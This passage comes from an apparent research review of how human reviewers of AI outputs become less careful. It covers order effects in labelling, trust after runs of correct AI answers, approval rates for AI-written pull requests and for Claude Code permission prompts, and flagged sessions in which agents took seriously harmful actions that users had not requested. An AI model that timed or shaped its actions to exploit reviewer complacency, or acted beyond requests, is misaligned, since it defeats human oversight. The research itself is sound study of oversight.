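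One rater reported a similar effect in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025). They felt that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next text a lower subjectivity score than they otherwise would have. This is only one person's impression, but it concerns a run of similar items, which most labelling studies don't examine.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, measured the influence of the previous item in ordinary labelling data, without arranging the items on purpose. Their basic equation is:

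current label = β0 + β1 × (previous label) + β2 × (expert label) + random error

The expert label represents what the item deserves, and β2 measures how closely workers follow it. If workers judge each item only on its merits, the previous label adds no information and β1 is zero. A positive β1 means a worker who has just given a high score tends to give the next item a higher score than it deserves, which is assimilation. A negative β1 means the worker tends to move away from the last answer, which could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, and the equation can't distinguish them.

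For yes/no tasks, the researchers used a version of the equation that predicts the odds of a yes and accounts for how often each worker said yes overall. In the first task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in the second, they decided which of two events happened first. After the researchers removed workers who gave the same answer to everything, β1 was −0.19 for the first task and −0.51 for the second. This means that if a worker had a 50% chance of choosing an answer when they hadn't chosen it last time, they had about a 45% chance in the first task and 38% in the second when they had. The asylum judges and umpires in the previous section also tended to reverse their last decision.

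The translation data showed the opposite pattern. Workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well machine translations of Spanish news preserved the meaning of a reference translation. These were judgments of AI outputs, though the systems dated from 2013. The value of β1 was 0.03 among the most reliable workers and 0.19 among those whose work failed the quality checks. For reliable workers it also fell during a session of 100 translations, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. Fatigue should have increased it, so Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers were still learning to use the scale at the beginning.

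The small coefficient of 0.03 probably understates the bias. The researchers had no expert scores for the translations, so they used the average score from at least 15 good workers instead. Those workers had all seen the translations in the same order. If a good translation led all of them to overrate the next one, the average for that next translation was too high, and the equation counted part of the bias as real quality.

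A simpler comparison avoids this problem. The researchers sorted the translations by whether the previous one had received a low, middle or high score. Those that followed a high score were rated 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12. One worker's mood or slow drift in scoring can't easily explain the remaining gap, because such differences should mostly cancel out across 15 people. Chance differences in quality between the two groups of translations could account for part of it.

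Putting other questions in between may weaken the effect. In another dataset, workers scored headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall, so six other ratings came between one headline's anger score and the next. Mathur and colleagues found no significant link between successive scores for any emotion, though with only 1,000 scores for each, they could have missed a small one.

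### Earlier questions about AI answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested for priming, the influence of an earlier question or task on a later judgment. People rated texts from four language models and some human-written reference answers. One group checked each text for up to ten kinds of error, such as false claims or repetition, and then gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group gave only the overall score. The overall scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error when the same people had checked for errors first.

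Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist primed the raters. That is plausible, since a person who has just looked for repetition is likely to take it into account. But each score in the first group was compared with errors marked by the same person, while the second group's scores were compared with errors marked by other people. Two judgments by one person usually agree better than judgments by two people, with or without priming. A cleaner test would compare both groups' scores with errors marked by a third group.

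The checklist changed each source's average score by at most 0.13 points, but the two best models swapped places and the human-written answers dropped from third to last of the five. Differences this small could be due to chance. Still, a company that publishes a ranking of close competitors should use the same questions, in the same order, for all of them.

A rater's overall impression of an answer can also affect how they judge specific aspects of it. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a model's answer to an unrelated prompt. The raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and more internal contradictions in them. Neither should depend on the prompt, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of what the user had asked. A rater who first notices that an answer is bad may therefore see errors that aren't there.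 It would be more worrying if an excellent opening led raters to overlook a later mistake, but this test didn't examine that.

Raters' preferences also depend on whether they see answers singly or in pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate course judge the same chatbot answers in both formats, at different times and in a new order. Each person's two sets of judgments gave the same preference, including "no preference", in 60% of cases. When two different people both saw the answers in pairs, they agreed in 59% of cases. Changing the format altered the results about as much as changing the rater did. Some of the inconsistency may not come from the format, because nobody judged the same answers twice in the same format.

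The study found no sign that raters favoured whichever answer came first. They preferred the first answer in 43% of pairs and the second in 37%, but they had also scored the first answers somewhat higher when rating each answer on its own.

### Small shifts in a shared order

The effects of item order in these studies are small, except when the tweets were deliberately arranged. If a rater who normally misses 16% of flawed outputs became 4.5 percentage points less likely to flag them, the miss rate would rise to 20.5%. The miss rate should rise far more if the rater learns that flaws are rare.

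Small shifts matter more when every rater sees the items in the same order. If the whole gap of 0.12 standard deviations in the translation data was bias, an item's average score was about 0.06 too high after a good translation and about 0.06 too low after a bad one. Adding raters wouldn't help, because they would all make the same mistake on the same item. If each of 15 raters saw the items in a separate random order, the shifts would mostly cancel, and the typical error from this source would fall to about 0.015 standard deviations.

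Whether the remaining bias does harm depends on how a company uses the scores. Mathur and colleagues expect little effect on a comparison of translation systems if each system's outputs are scattered randomly through the list. But the bias stays in the scores of individual translations, which developers may use to find errors or train other models. Someone could also make a system look worse by always showing its output after a bad translation.

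Companies don't always show raters items in random order. In active learning, software picks the items whose labels should help a model most, so raters may see many difficult or similar items together. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, recommends random order in general, but notes that active learning can reduce the amount of labelling enough to justify some order bias.

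## Experiments that place AI errors after correct AI outputs

The labelling studies show how one item affects the next, but the researchers did not deliberately put a flaw after a run of correct outputs. A few experiments with AI outputs come closer. In one, people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. In another, with more than twice as many people, three correct outputs in a row had no detectable effect. The experiments differ in several ways, but the most important difference is probably whether people could tell that the earlier outputs were correct.

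### The same outputs in a different order

Researchers can study first impressions by showing everyone the same AI outputs and changing only the order. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some people saw all the correct labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. About half the participants had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the rest knew little about insects.

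The order affected trained participants' trust but not novices'. Trained participants who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lost it when the wrong labels appeared, and 21 of the 28 described this decline afterwards. Those who saw the wrong labels first mostly stayed distrustful, although every label in the second half was correct. Only 8 of those 27 said their trust had risen. Novices overestimated the AI's accuracy in both orders, probably because they couldn't recognise its errors.

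Nourani and colleagues reported people's trust but not how many errors they caught. The trained group's trust fell, so they very likely noticed many of the wrong labels, even after 19 correct ones in a row.

A second experiment did count mistakes. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, gave 110 students an AI that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff followed rules, such as always cutting carrots on rectangular boards. The AI recognised some ingredients well and others badly. About half the students began with four rules that depended on its strengths and finished with four that depended on its weaknesses. The others worked in the reverse order.

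Students who saw the AI's strengths first gave more wrong answers about the rules. The difference was about half a standard deviation, and it was no smaller when the AI explained its results. Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression made people rely on the AI too much.

That may be right, but the mistake count covers all the rules, so we can't tell whether the extra mistakes came at the end, where the AI was weak. Fatigue could also have contributed, because students who began with the strengths met the weaknesses when they were most tired. At the end, the two groups gave similar estimates of how well the AI recognised the things it was bad at. If a good start had taught students that the AI rarely made mistakes, those who saw the strengths first should have given higher estimates. Students who met the weaknesses first did underestimate the AI's accuracy on the things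 it was good at.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, point out that the students in the kitchen experiment chose which videos to inspect and couldn't correct the AI. Their own two experiments, with 713 people in total, were closer to accept-or-correct review. In the first, 359 people looked at 40 blurred photographs, each with a box where an AI had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds to confirm each box or drag it to the right place. The AI's accuracy fell from 80% in the first half to 40% in the second for one group, rose from 40% to 80% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

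The researchers measured how much of the AI's box a person's final box still covered. For wrong boxes on hard pictures, the average was 0.24 when the AI got worse, 0.24 when it stayed the same and 0.19 when it got better. Compared with a steady AI, early errors therefore made people slightly less willing to accept wrong boxes, but a good start did not make them more willing.

Even these small numbers are higher than the rate at which people accepted errors. Half the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face, so someone who corrected every box perfectly would have scored 0.125. On easy pictures the averages were between 0.13 and 0.15, so people hardly ever left a wrong box in place.

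The accuracy of people's boxes shows no sign of complacency. When the AI's box was wrong, the final boxes of people whose AI got worse covered 70% of the face on average, compared with 67% for people with the steady AI. Practice may explain the difference, since people whose AI got worse saw most of the wrong boxes in the second half. The difference may also be noise, as Pesenti and colleagues say, especially since everyone in a group saw the pictures in the same order.

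In the second experiment, 354 people worked through 40 pictures with an AI that was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate. They then read that the AI was being updated, and all completed the same second session, in which the AI was 60% accurate. The AI's accuracy in the first session did not significantly affect how much people agreed with it in the second. When the AI's box was wrong, people who had started with the 80% accurate AI covered 70% of the face and those who had started with the 40% accurate AI covered 68%, whereas complacency would produce lower coverage after the more accurate AI.

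Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. This would matter to companies that often update their models. But every group heard about an update, so the experiment can't show whether the announcement caused the result.

### Three correct suggestions or three wrong ones

The largest experiment used the emissions tables described in the first section. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggestions by hand, which let them control where the errors appeared. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. The last seven, shown in random order, were the same for everyone, and four of them were wrong.

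The first three suggestions made no detectable difference to misses, false alarms or accuracy on the last seven. The paper shows these results only in a chart, but a large effect would probably have been detected. With about 1,390 workers in each half, the margin of error for a difference in miss rates is less than four percentage points.

A rater who learned quickly from the opening would have shown a much larger difference. The rater in the earlier example has d' = 2, starts with no idea of the error rate and always learns whether past suggestions were right. Halfway through the last seven, that rater would miss about 25% of errors after a correct opening and 7% after a wrong one.

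Unlike this imaginary rater, the workers received no feedback, and a tutorial had already shown them one correct and one wrong suggestion, so they knew from the start that the AI made mistakes. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may have already held firm beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't change, or may have judged each table separately.

The effect could also have worn off quickly. The software didn't record the order of the last seven tables, so the researchers couldn't check whether workers were more trusting on the fourth table and less so afterwards. They warn that ten tables may be too few for fatigue or changes in behaviour to appear.

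### Effort, attitudes and pay

The same experiment tested whether people approve more when disagreeing takes extra work. Half the workers had to type the right figure whenever they flagged a suggestion, while the others could flag one without correcting it. Workers who had to type a correction flagged fewer suggestions, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms, as expected if the extra work raises the threshold for flagging.

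Overall accuracy was nevertheless slightly higher when workers had to type corrections, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that controlled for workers' characteristics. Accuracy may not have fallen partly because of one table, where the suggested figure for BlackBerry was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting rules. Since 79% of workers flagged that figure, anything that discouraged flagging would have improved the results for that table.

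A company that mainly wants to catch errors would still be worse off with the typing requirement. Beck and colleagues recommend that one group of people judge the suggestions and another correct them, so that judges have no extra work when they answer "incorrect".

Attitudes to AI mattered more than the opening run. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably later missed more errors and were less accurate, though they also flagged fewer correct figures as errors. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but other differences between the workers could still explain them.

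Scepticism helped here partly because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. If only 2% had been wrong, the same scepticism would have produced far more false alarms than caught errors and might have lowered accuracy. An employer should check how often its own AI makes mistakes before hiring sceptics because of this result.

Offering a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Half the workers learned before they started that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of their £1.95. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or workers may already have been doing their best. They caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules, which a bonus doesn't provide.

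### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts had longer runs and rarer errors. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

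Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers would have added little as a second check, since they caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through.

Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. A long run can't explain most of the misses, since five out of six testers already missed the command early on. But the block rate fell by about 70%, which is a large effect if the run caused it.

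Anthropic doesn't say how many testers are behind each figure, but the overall rate gives a rough limit. If testers never caught more than 17% at any stage, at most about 300 testers could have seen the command after 50 or more prompts, so the 5% figure is based on about 15 catches or fewer. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the drop unless the late group was very small.

The cause of the fall is less certain. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the group who met the command late may have contained more careless testers from the beginning, because someone who approves everything within a second gets through more prompts than someone who reads them. Even if the position was random, testers who met the command later had also been working for longer, so fatigue may have contributed to the fall as well as the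 run.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than programmers whose own files were at risk. Anthropic published the results to argue for replacing manual approval with its automated check. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a group with less at stake might have reported more of the details that readers need, such as how often testers refused safe commands. That rate would help to show whether testers had become more reluctant to object or had stopped reading.

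### Finding out whether the AI was right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback directly. In one experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. About half then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true.

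In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it argued against the correct answer that the student had been most sure of. The researchers also decided at random which students would learn the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer in the fifth conversation:

| First four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
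|---|---|---|
| Adviser always right | 67% | 38% |
| Adviser always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, the students' reliance on the adviser differed by 46 percentage points depending on its record. Without feedback, the difference was ten points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

The 46-point difference combines the effect of four right answers with that of four wrong ones, so the top row is more useful for judging the effect of a run of correct outputs. All the students in that row had an adviser that was right four times, but 67% of those who knew this accepted its next error, compared with 38% of those who didn't. With about 50 students in each group, chance is unlikely to explain a 29-point gap.

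The adviser disagreed with students in two of the first four conversations, on questions where they had been confident. Students who had a reliable adviser and received feedback therefore also learned that they had been wrong both times and the AI had been right. A rater who approves four correct summaries does not learn this, so an ordinary run of correct outputs may influence raters less than this one influenced students.

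The AI also gave arguments for its answers, which most flawed outputs don't do. The other half of the students saw only a short message stating the supposed answer. These messages persuaded far fewer people, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% of these students gave up their correct answer after four correct messages and 6% after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

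Students without feedback could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet those who had a wrong adviser were no more suspicious of it in the fifth conversation. The earlier calculation for a rater without feedback assumed that people learn from their own verdicts, but these students seem to have learned little from the many false claims they rejected.

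In another of the experiments, Jones and colleagues recruited paid participants online, gave them all feedback and used the newer GPT-5. People adopted the AI's answer in 83% of first disagreements, before it had any track record. After four right answers, they adopted it 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase. However, the AI had been right more often in the first disagreements than in the last ones, which made its early answers easier to accept. Against a fairer baseline of 74%, the increase was just significant. After two right and two wrong answers, people adopted the AI's answer 55% of the time. Trust in the AI started high, and errors lowered it more than correct answers raised it.

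A good record had a much smaller effect on how often people followed human advisers. People adopted the advisers' answers 51% of the time after four right answers and 45% after a mixed record. This could mean that people expect machines to be more consistent than humans. But the human advisers often gave poor explanations even when they were right, which may have cancelled out the benefit of a good record.

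People can also be slow to regain trust in an AI. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people judge 60 AI answers to invented questions, using only the AI's stated confidence. Participants bet up to 10 cents on each judgment and then learned whether the AI had been right. After the first ten questions, some participants saw five wrong answers with high confidence scores. They bet an average of 5 cents, against 7 cents for people who never saw such answers, and judged less accurately (78% against 89%). In a related comparison, bets were still lower in the last 20 questions, at 5.3 cents against 6.8.

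By then, people had seen at least 25 ordinary answers since the bad ones. About 30% of them were also wrong, though with lower confidence scores. Still, the result suggests that a rater who has recently noticed a serious AI error may resist the effect of a run of mostly correct answers for some time.

### Why the results differ

The experiments that varied the order of right and wrong outputs used very different tasks:

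| Experiment | Good start | Errors afterwards | Evidence that the start was good | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues, insects | 19 correct in a row | 21 of 21 | Own knowledge | More trust, but only among trained people |
| Nourani and colleagues, kitchen rules | Four rules on the AI's strengths | Four rules on its weaknesses | The videos | More mistakes in total |
| Pesenti and colleagues, one session | 16 correct out of 20 | 12 of 20 | Own judgment | No more acceptance of errors than with a steady AI |
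| Beck and colleagues | 3 correct in a row | 4 of 7 | The emissions tables | None detected |
| Anthropic | Up to 50 or more prompts | 1 in a session | Work continued normally | Catches fell from about 17% to 5% |
| Jones and colleagues, confident students | 4 correct in a row | 1 of 1 | Feedback for some | 67% accepted the error with feedback, 38% without |

The length of the run of correct outputs doesn't explain the results by itself. Four correct answers strongly influenced students who knew the answers were correct, while sixteen good boxes out of twenty had no measurable influence. Longer runs may still matter, but only Anthropic tested more than 20 outputs before an error, and its experiment may not have randomized the error's position.

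Errors were also far more common in some experiments than in others, making up more than half of the later outputs in the emissions experiment and in the second half of the face experiment when the AI got worse. Six out of seven workers with a correct opening met a wrong figure within the next two tables, which would have given them an early reason to be more careful if they had become too trusting. These experiments resemble a good AI suddenly breaking down, whereas companies usually worry about one that keeps working well and makes a rare mistake.

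Feedback seems to matter more than either of these. Jones and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they assigned feedback at random and kept the rest of the task the same. A lack of feedback could also explain why three correct suggestions had no effect on the emissions workers, who never learned whether their verdicts were right. The testers at the permission prompts are harder to classify, because nobody told them that the earlier commands were safe, but they could see that nothing had gone wrong.

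People were also easier to influence when they found the question hard, as signal detection theory predicts. The order of errors changed how readily people accepted wrong boxes only when the face was hard to find. When Jones and colleagues used the questions that students were least sure about, 95% followed the adviser after four right answers and feedback, compared with 67% when students were confident in their answers.

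The dangerous commands don't fit this pattern, because Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous. A professional tester who read one should usually have recognised the problem. If so, most of the misses happened because testers didn't read the command, rather than because they read it and gave it the benefit of the doubt.

Having other work to do may explain this difference. The people who checked emissions figures and face boxes had no other task, while the testers had a coding task that the prompts interrupted. Other tasks made the same difference in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation. Small effects in pure checking tasks may therefore be weak evidence about programmers who approve commands while working on something else.

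### The five accounts

A constant habit of saying yes could explain why so many testers approved the dangerous command even at the start, and why good early outputs from the AI made no difference to the emissions workers. But it can't explain why the same four right answers had a much larger effect with feedback, since the students in both groups should have had the same habit.

If people learn the error rate, a good record should make them accept more answers, whether right or wrong. The feedback results fit this well. In the experiment that gave feedback to unsure students, the students accepted 96% of false answers after four right answers and 71% after a mixed record. They accepted 95% and 80% of all answers, respectively. But the students could hardly tell true answers from false ones on these questions, so the experiment couldn't show whether a good record also reduces sensitivity.

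Learning could also explain part of the fall in Anthropic's experiment. For a rater with d' = 2 who weighs misses and false alarms equally, a rise in misses from 83% to 95% corresponds to a fall in the expected error rate from 2% to 0.5%. If the rater's starting estimate of 2% carries as much weight as 50 earlier prompts, they would miss 90% of dangerous commands after 50 more safe prompts and 95% after about 150. Unless sessions were very long, something else probably contributed.

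Reduced attention is the most likely explanation, given how obvious the commands were and how much other work the testers had. There is less evidence of it in other experiments. Workers in the emissions experiment spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one, but they may have become quicker with practice. Beck and colleagues don't report whether workers sped up more after a correct opening than after a wrong one.

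The emissions experiment also provides some evidence that people don't quickly form a habit of repeating the same answer. An accurate worker pressed "Correct" three times in a row with one opening and "Incorrect" three times in a row with the other, but the later verdicts were the same after both. Fifty approvals might create a stronger habit than three. Anthropic's testers always approved with the same answer, so their results can't separate this habit from a lack of attention.

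None of the experiments clearly shows people becoming more suspicious after a run of correct outputs, as the gambler's fallacy and contrast predict. Two results go in that direction. People whose AI got worse made better corrections, but the difference is very small. Students with a reliable adviser and no feedback accepted errors less often, but that difference isn't statistically significant. The null result among the emissions workers doesn't rule out that a weak expectation that an error was due cancelled out some learning.

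A version of Anthropic's experiment could distinguish between more of these explanations. Researchers would put the dangerous command after 5, 20 or 50 safe ones, with the number chosen at random, and give some testers a long break just before it to reduce fatigue. They would also include safe commands that look alarming. Testers who had learned that danger was rare should approve more of both the dangerous commands and the alarming but safe ones, but still distinguish between them. Testers who had stopped reading should approve both kinds equally often.

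## Records of reviewers at work

Programmers now approve AI-written code and commands every day, and their software records each decision. These records come from real projects and cover longer periods than the experiments do. They show that people approve more as they gain experience, but because nobody planted known flaws in the work, we can't tell whether they also miss more flaws.

### Approvals of AI-written code

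On GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, a pull request is a proposed change to a project. A reviewer can approve it, request changes or just comment. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed pull requests from AI agents at least ten times between January and July 2025. Their average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

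The researchers also divided the reviews of the 173 most active people into ten stages of experience. The approval rate rose gradually from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.8% in the last.

These percentages count reviews, not pull requests. Someone who comments twice on a pull request and then approves it has an approval rate of 33%, even though the pull request was approved. The rate would rise if pull requests needed fewer rounds of discussion. An earlier paper on the same data, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), reports that requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews across the ten stages, while approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points. Most of the rise in approvals must therefore have come from a drop in comment-only reviews.

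If reviewers had started to read less carefully, their comments might have become vaguer. Yu, Liu and Zhang analysed 10,104 comments on four measures: the variety of their vocabulary; the unpredictability of their words; their references to specific code, files or lines; and whether they asked a question, proposed an action or included code. None fell significantly with experience.

The records cover only the comments people wrote. *Habituation at the Gate* reports that the average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79, and the average number of words per review from 18.6 to 13.5. Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were about as long as before.

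*Habituation at the Gate* treats this as a sign of less careful inspection, partly because comments fell most among people whose approval rates rose. That is possible, but reviewers often comment because they want something changed, so better code would also lead to fewer comments and more approvals. The median time from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably waiting, and nobody measured reading time.

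Yu, Liu and Zhang did find one change in the comments. They used a language model to convert each comment into numbers that represent its meaning, and found that people's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than chance would predict. They suggest that companies could use this method to monitor reviewers for habituation. However, a reviewer who moves to another part of a project will also write about different things, so the program they trained to tell late comments from early ones does not necessarily detect carelessness.

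### Lazier reviewers, better code or justified trust

Reviewers may have approved more changes because they stopped looking closely, because the agents wrote better code, or because the reviewers had learned which changes were safe to approve. Each explanation could produce the same rise. In an invented example, 51% of changes are sound at the start, and the reviewer approves half of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones.

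| | Changes that are sound | Sound changes approved | Flawed changes approved | Overall approval rate | Flawed share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 51% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| Less careful reviewer | 51% | 50% | 23% | 37% | 31% |
| Better code | 67% | 50% | 10% | 37% | 9% |
| Justified trust | 51% | 62% | 10% | 37% | 13% |

The approval rate is the same in the last three rows, but the share of approved changes that are flawed ranges from 9% to 31%. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to know which changes were flawed. Yu, Liu and Zhang acknowledge that they didn't have this data and that the code may have improved.

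In January 2025, people approved AI-written code less often than human-written code (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, they approved AI-written code more often than human-written code, by about ten points. A general rise in leniency doesn't explain the shift, because approval of human-written code in the same projects did not go up. The typical size of the AI-written changes hardly moved, so reviewers weren't getting smaller changes, though the quality of the changes may have improved.

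*Habituation at the Gate* also looked at people who reviewed the work of more than one agent. Their approval rates for Codex, Copilot and Devin rose by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This suggests that the reviewers had changed, though the agents may instead have all improved at about the same time, since their makers updated them during 2025. The paper found that approvals were more closely related to a person's experience than to the date, but the two are difficult to separate because every reviewer's experience increases over time and half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer.

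### What happened to the code afterwards

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked staff to double their output with AI. Within months, automated reviewers were covering more of the code changes than people were. Each human reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, and more of their reviews were approvals without a comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did later fixes.

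These results are evidence against the view that hasty approvals let in a lot of bad code. They don't show that people reviewed as well as before, because automated reviewers had taken over much of the checking and may have caught what people missed. Counts of reversals and fixes also include only the flaws that somebody noticed. And when output doubles, a constant reversal rate means twice as many reversals.

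*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) describes an automated quality check of 1,210 bug fixes that AI agents had written and projects had accepted. The check found new problems in the code, a few of them serious bugs, but the study didn't test whether reviewers let more problems through over time. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced later bugs back to the changes that had caused them. It suggests that a decline in such changes could come from better reviewing or better AI models, so data on defects may not show which is responsible unless researchers also examine the changes that reviewers rejected.

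Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in the same GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. When people took part, they were often giving the agent instructions instead of evaluating its work. The 400 repeat reviewers may therefore be more conscientious than most, and some of their comments may be instructions rather than judgments.

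*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written code changes than of other code changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that it came mostly from a few prolific people.

### What a 97% approval rate proves

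Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. If 30 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would refuse exactly those 30 and have the same approval rate. Someone who refused 30 requests at random would also approve 97%, but would catch about one harmful request on average.

An approval rate proves that reviewers missed harmful requests only if harmful requests outnumber refusals. If 10% of requests were harmful and reviewers refused 3% of all requests, they must have missed at least 70% of the harmful ones. If only 0.5% were harmful, reviewers who refused 3% of all requests could have caught all of the harmful ones or none.

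Nobody knows what share of requests are harmful, but it is probably small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by AI agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Many of those were probably harmless, since the category includes sending an email to a customer. If harmful requests are that rare, most refusals at a permission prompt must be of harmless commands, perhaps because the user wanted the agent to try something else.

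Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 61% of the plans it presents, a much lower rate than for commands, so they don't just approve everything. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, while a command to run a test rarely gives anyone a reason to object. Rejecting a plan can also be an ordinary step in improving it.

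### Standing permissions and unintended harm

Users can also stop Claude Code from asking for permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were very broad. Some allowed any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

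A person who makes such a rule after fifty safe commands is responding to that run of safe commands, but any later misses won't appear in the approval rate because the person is no longer prompted. If the rules remove mostly routine commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier, and a careful user should refuse more of them. Approvals instead rose between Anthropic's two published figures, from 93% in an earlier post to 97% in August 2026. But the users and the models also changed in the meantime, so this is weak evidence of less careful review.

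Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt more often. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted rose with experience from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users monitor the agent instead of approving each step, which is consistent with their having learned what to trust.

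The interruptions are only partial evidence of good monitoring. People who approve each step have less need to interrupt, and some interruptions happened because Claude was slow or had already done enough. People who reached 750 sessions within a few months may also have differed from other users from the start.

Anthropic also compared serious harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checks contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. An AI model graded both the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

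These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety system flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 with automated checks. The flagged sessions would include 63 seriously harmful ones with manual approval and 72 with automated checks, so automated checks would have more despite the lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its system flagged in each mode, so we can't calculate the overall risk.

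The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and users had chosen the mode themselves. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. The comparison can't show whether people missed more after a run of safe commands, because it doesn't include when in a session the harm occurred.

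### Why people stop reading prompts

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered survey questions about permission requests from AI agents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default.

Some interviewees described how a run of requests affected them. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third said they had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read anything.

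Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, heard similar reasons from 12 regular users of generative AI. They checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, and when the AI had done well before. Some had decided not to check, while others noticed only afterwards that they hadn't. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

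These accounts make it plausible that people learn to expect few errors and also read less, but they can't show how many errors people miss as a result. The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour. People who don't notice that they have stopped checking can't report it, so surveys like this one may understate the problem.

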